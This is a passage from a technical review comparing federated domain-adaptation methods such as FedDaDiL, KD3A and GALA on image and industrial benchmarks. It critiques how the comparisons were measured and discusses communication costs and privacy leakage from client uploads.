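| FADA | 84.4% | – | – |
| KD3A | 88.0% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| Co-MDA | 87.8% | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| FedDaDiL, ensembling | 89.8% | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| FedDaDiL, reconstruction | 90.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% |
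| De-FedDaDiL, ensembling | 88.9% | 77.3% | – |
| De-FedDaDiL, reconstruction | 88.8% | 77.1% | – |
| DeFed-GMM-DaDiL | 88.8% | 77.9% | – |

Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues report 75.4% for reconstruction on Adaptiope, but the three target scores they give average 75.8%. FADA has no result on the two larger benchmarks because it clusters each batch's features into as many groups as there are classes, and a large enough batch didn't fit on their graphics card.

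FedAvg does well on the small benchmarks. It beats FADA on Office 31, and on ImageCLEF (2,400 images from four collections) its 83.6% accuracy beats KD3A, Co-MDA and FADA. This matters for privacy because under FedAvg the target sends nothing. On Office-Home, the target would gain two percentage points by taking part in the dictionary stage, a gain that may not be worth exposing its atoms.

Adaptation helps much more when the target looks very different from the sources. On Adaptiope's computer-generated images, FedAvg reached 41.3% accuracy and FedDaDiL about 62%.

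On Adaptiope, FedDaDiL has a higher average accuracy than KD3A only because it is almost 13 points better on the computer-generated images. KD3A is nine points better on the real-life photographs (83.3% against 74.4%) and about one point better on the product photographs. On Office 31, nearly all of FedDaDiL's advantage comes from the Amazon domain, where it scores about 71% and KD3A 65%. Both score above 98% on the other two domains.

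The methods differ more on signals from machines. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues tested the first version of FedDaDiL on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 29 classes of operating condition and six domains. FedDaDiL averaged 84% accuracy, FedAvg 70% and KD3A 65%. The paper prints 72.5% for FedAvg's average, but that repeats its score on the sixth target. KD3A's average is lower than FedAvg's because of one target, on which KD3A scored 19% and FedAvg 47%. The two are practically equal on the other five. Learning the dictionary on pooled data gave 86%, so federating it lowered accuracy by about two points.

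With SHOT, T adapts on its own machines and sends nothing, but gives up some accuracy. In comparisons by Feng and colleagues, SHOT was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than KD3A on Caltech-Office and about two points less accurate on digits. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, SHOT reached 44.2% and KD3A 51.1%, while a model trained on the sources without adaptation reached 40.6%.

### Who did the measuring

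Nearly all of these results come from researchers comparing their own methods with others. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues produced most of the figures in the accuracy table by running their competitors' published code, and took Co-MDA's Office-Home result from its developers. Clain and colleagues repeat these figures in 2025 and 2026 and add only results for their own methods, so the three papers amount to one comparison.

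Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues seem to have treated competing methods fairly in one respect. They used newer pretrained weights for every method, and KD3A did better on Office-Home than Co-MDA's developers had reported. But they searched for the best number of atoms, points and batch size for FedDaDiL on each benchmark, while KD3A and Co-MDA kept their published settings. In practice, the target domain has no labels to guide such a search. This matters little on Office-Home, where the 36 settings they tried averaged 77.6% and the best reached 78.0%. They don't report repeated runs in the main table, so I would ignore differences of less than a percentage point.

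At least one baseline is mislabeled. On Caltech-Office, the FedAvg scores that Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues report are identical, on every target, to those Feng and colleagues had published for a model trained on pooled source data. FedProx, a close relative of FedAvg, scored almost four points higher, so comparing FedDaDiL with the FedAvg figures overstates its gain over federated training without adaptation on that dataset.

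The most nearly independent comparison is in the 2026 conference paper that introduces GALA, though several of GALA's developers also worked on FREDA. The paper doesn't test FedDaDiL. Its KD3A results on the standard digit benchmark (92.0%) and Caltech-Office (97.9%) match those of Feng and colleagues on every target, including the standard deviations, so they were almost certainly copied.

The GALA team ran its own tests of KD3A and FACT with increasing numbers of sources. KD3A's accuracy stayed stable up to nine sources, while FACT's became erratic beyond nine. With all 18 digit domains, GALA averaged 94.4% over nine targets and FACT averaged 90.3%. (The paper gives these averages as 92.9% and 87.6%, but those figures repeat the scores on the last target.) Nobody outside the group that developed FedDaDiL appears to have published a test of it.

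### Fewer rounds and longer local training

In experiments on DomainNet, Feng and colleagues varied how often KD3A's clients synchronise. The table shows the upload traffic for one source, at 178 MB per model.

| Synchronisations per pass through the data | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic per pass | 36 MB | 89 MB | 178 MB | 356 MB | 1.8 GB | 17.8 GB |
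| KD3A | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| FADA | 39.2% | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.8% | 41.5% |

Reducing KD3A's synchronisations from 100 to one cuts its traffic a hundredfold and lowers its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. FADA loses a similar amount, but it needs all 100 synchronisations to beat the unadapted model by just one point.

On a smaller benchmark, KD3A tolerates infrequent communication much less well. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues increased the number of passes that clients make between rounds on Office 31:

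| Local passes per round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KD3A | 87.8% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 65.9% |
| Co-MDA | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 84.2% |
| FedDaDiL, ensembling | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| FedDaDiL, reconstruction | 89.8% | 90.4% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 89.4% |

With ten local passes, KD3A is 20 points worse than FedAvg without adaptation. Feng and colleagues tested no more than five, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, though KD3A lost more at five passes on Office 31 than on DomainNet.

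The table's comparison somewhat favours FedDaDiL. A local pass in KD3A retrains the whole network, and the averaged network is poor if the clients' networks drift apart. A local pass in FedDaDiL only moves the points of the atoms, because the encoder is fixed by then. The clients trained it in an earlier stage, synchronising after every pass. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues show that the second stage tolerates long local training, but they don't show that the whole method does.

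### Does sending less protect more?

KD3A resists image reconstruction because each message combines a full pass through the data. Feng and colleagues credit the small number of messages instead, but if a client sent the gradient of a single batch only once a month, an attacker could still try to rebuild the images in that batch.

Sending more messages reveals more when each one gives only a noisy estimate. If a server's estimate of a class share is typically off by 10 percentage points in each round, and the errors are independent, averaging over 100 rounds reduces the typical error to 1 point. With fewer rounds, attacks that compare totals from different groups of clients also have less data to use, and each client can add less noise per message for the same differential privacy guarantee.

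Extra rounds help the attacker less than this suggests, because errors that are the same in every round, such as those from a difference between scanners, don't average out.

Cutting rounds doesn't protect a client's class mix if a single message contains it exactly, and one mixture can reveal more about a distribution than many models or gradients. Over 100 rounds of FedAvg, a hospital uploads 17.8 GB, and the server can only estimate its class mix from those uploads. With FedPFT, the hospital uploads 11 MB once, less than a thousandth as much, but the server can read the class mix directly from the counts, which take up 260 bytes. It also gets the averages and variances of each class.

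GALA is a milder example. In each round, every client, including T, sends the server one average feature vector per class, using its own model's predictions instead of labels to assign the classes. These vectors add about 1% to a source's traffic. They show the server what T's images look like, which it needs to know to weight the sources, but they don't include T's class mix.

Large messages are risky because they can carry a lot of private data. The dictionary that an Office-Home client returns in one round could hold the features of all its images. Running ten local passes instead of one would blur the features that a server can recover from the returned atoms, and would lower accuracy by about one point or less. This would help protect records but do much less to protect the barycentric coordinates.
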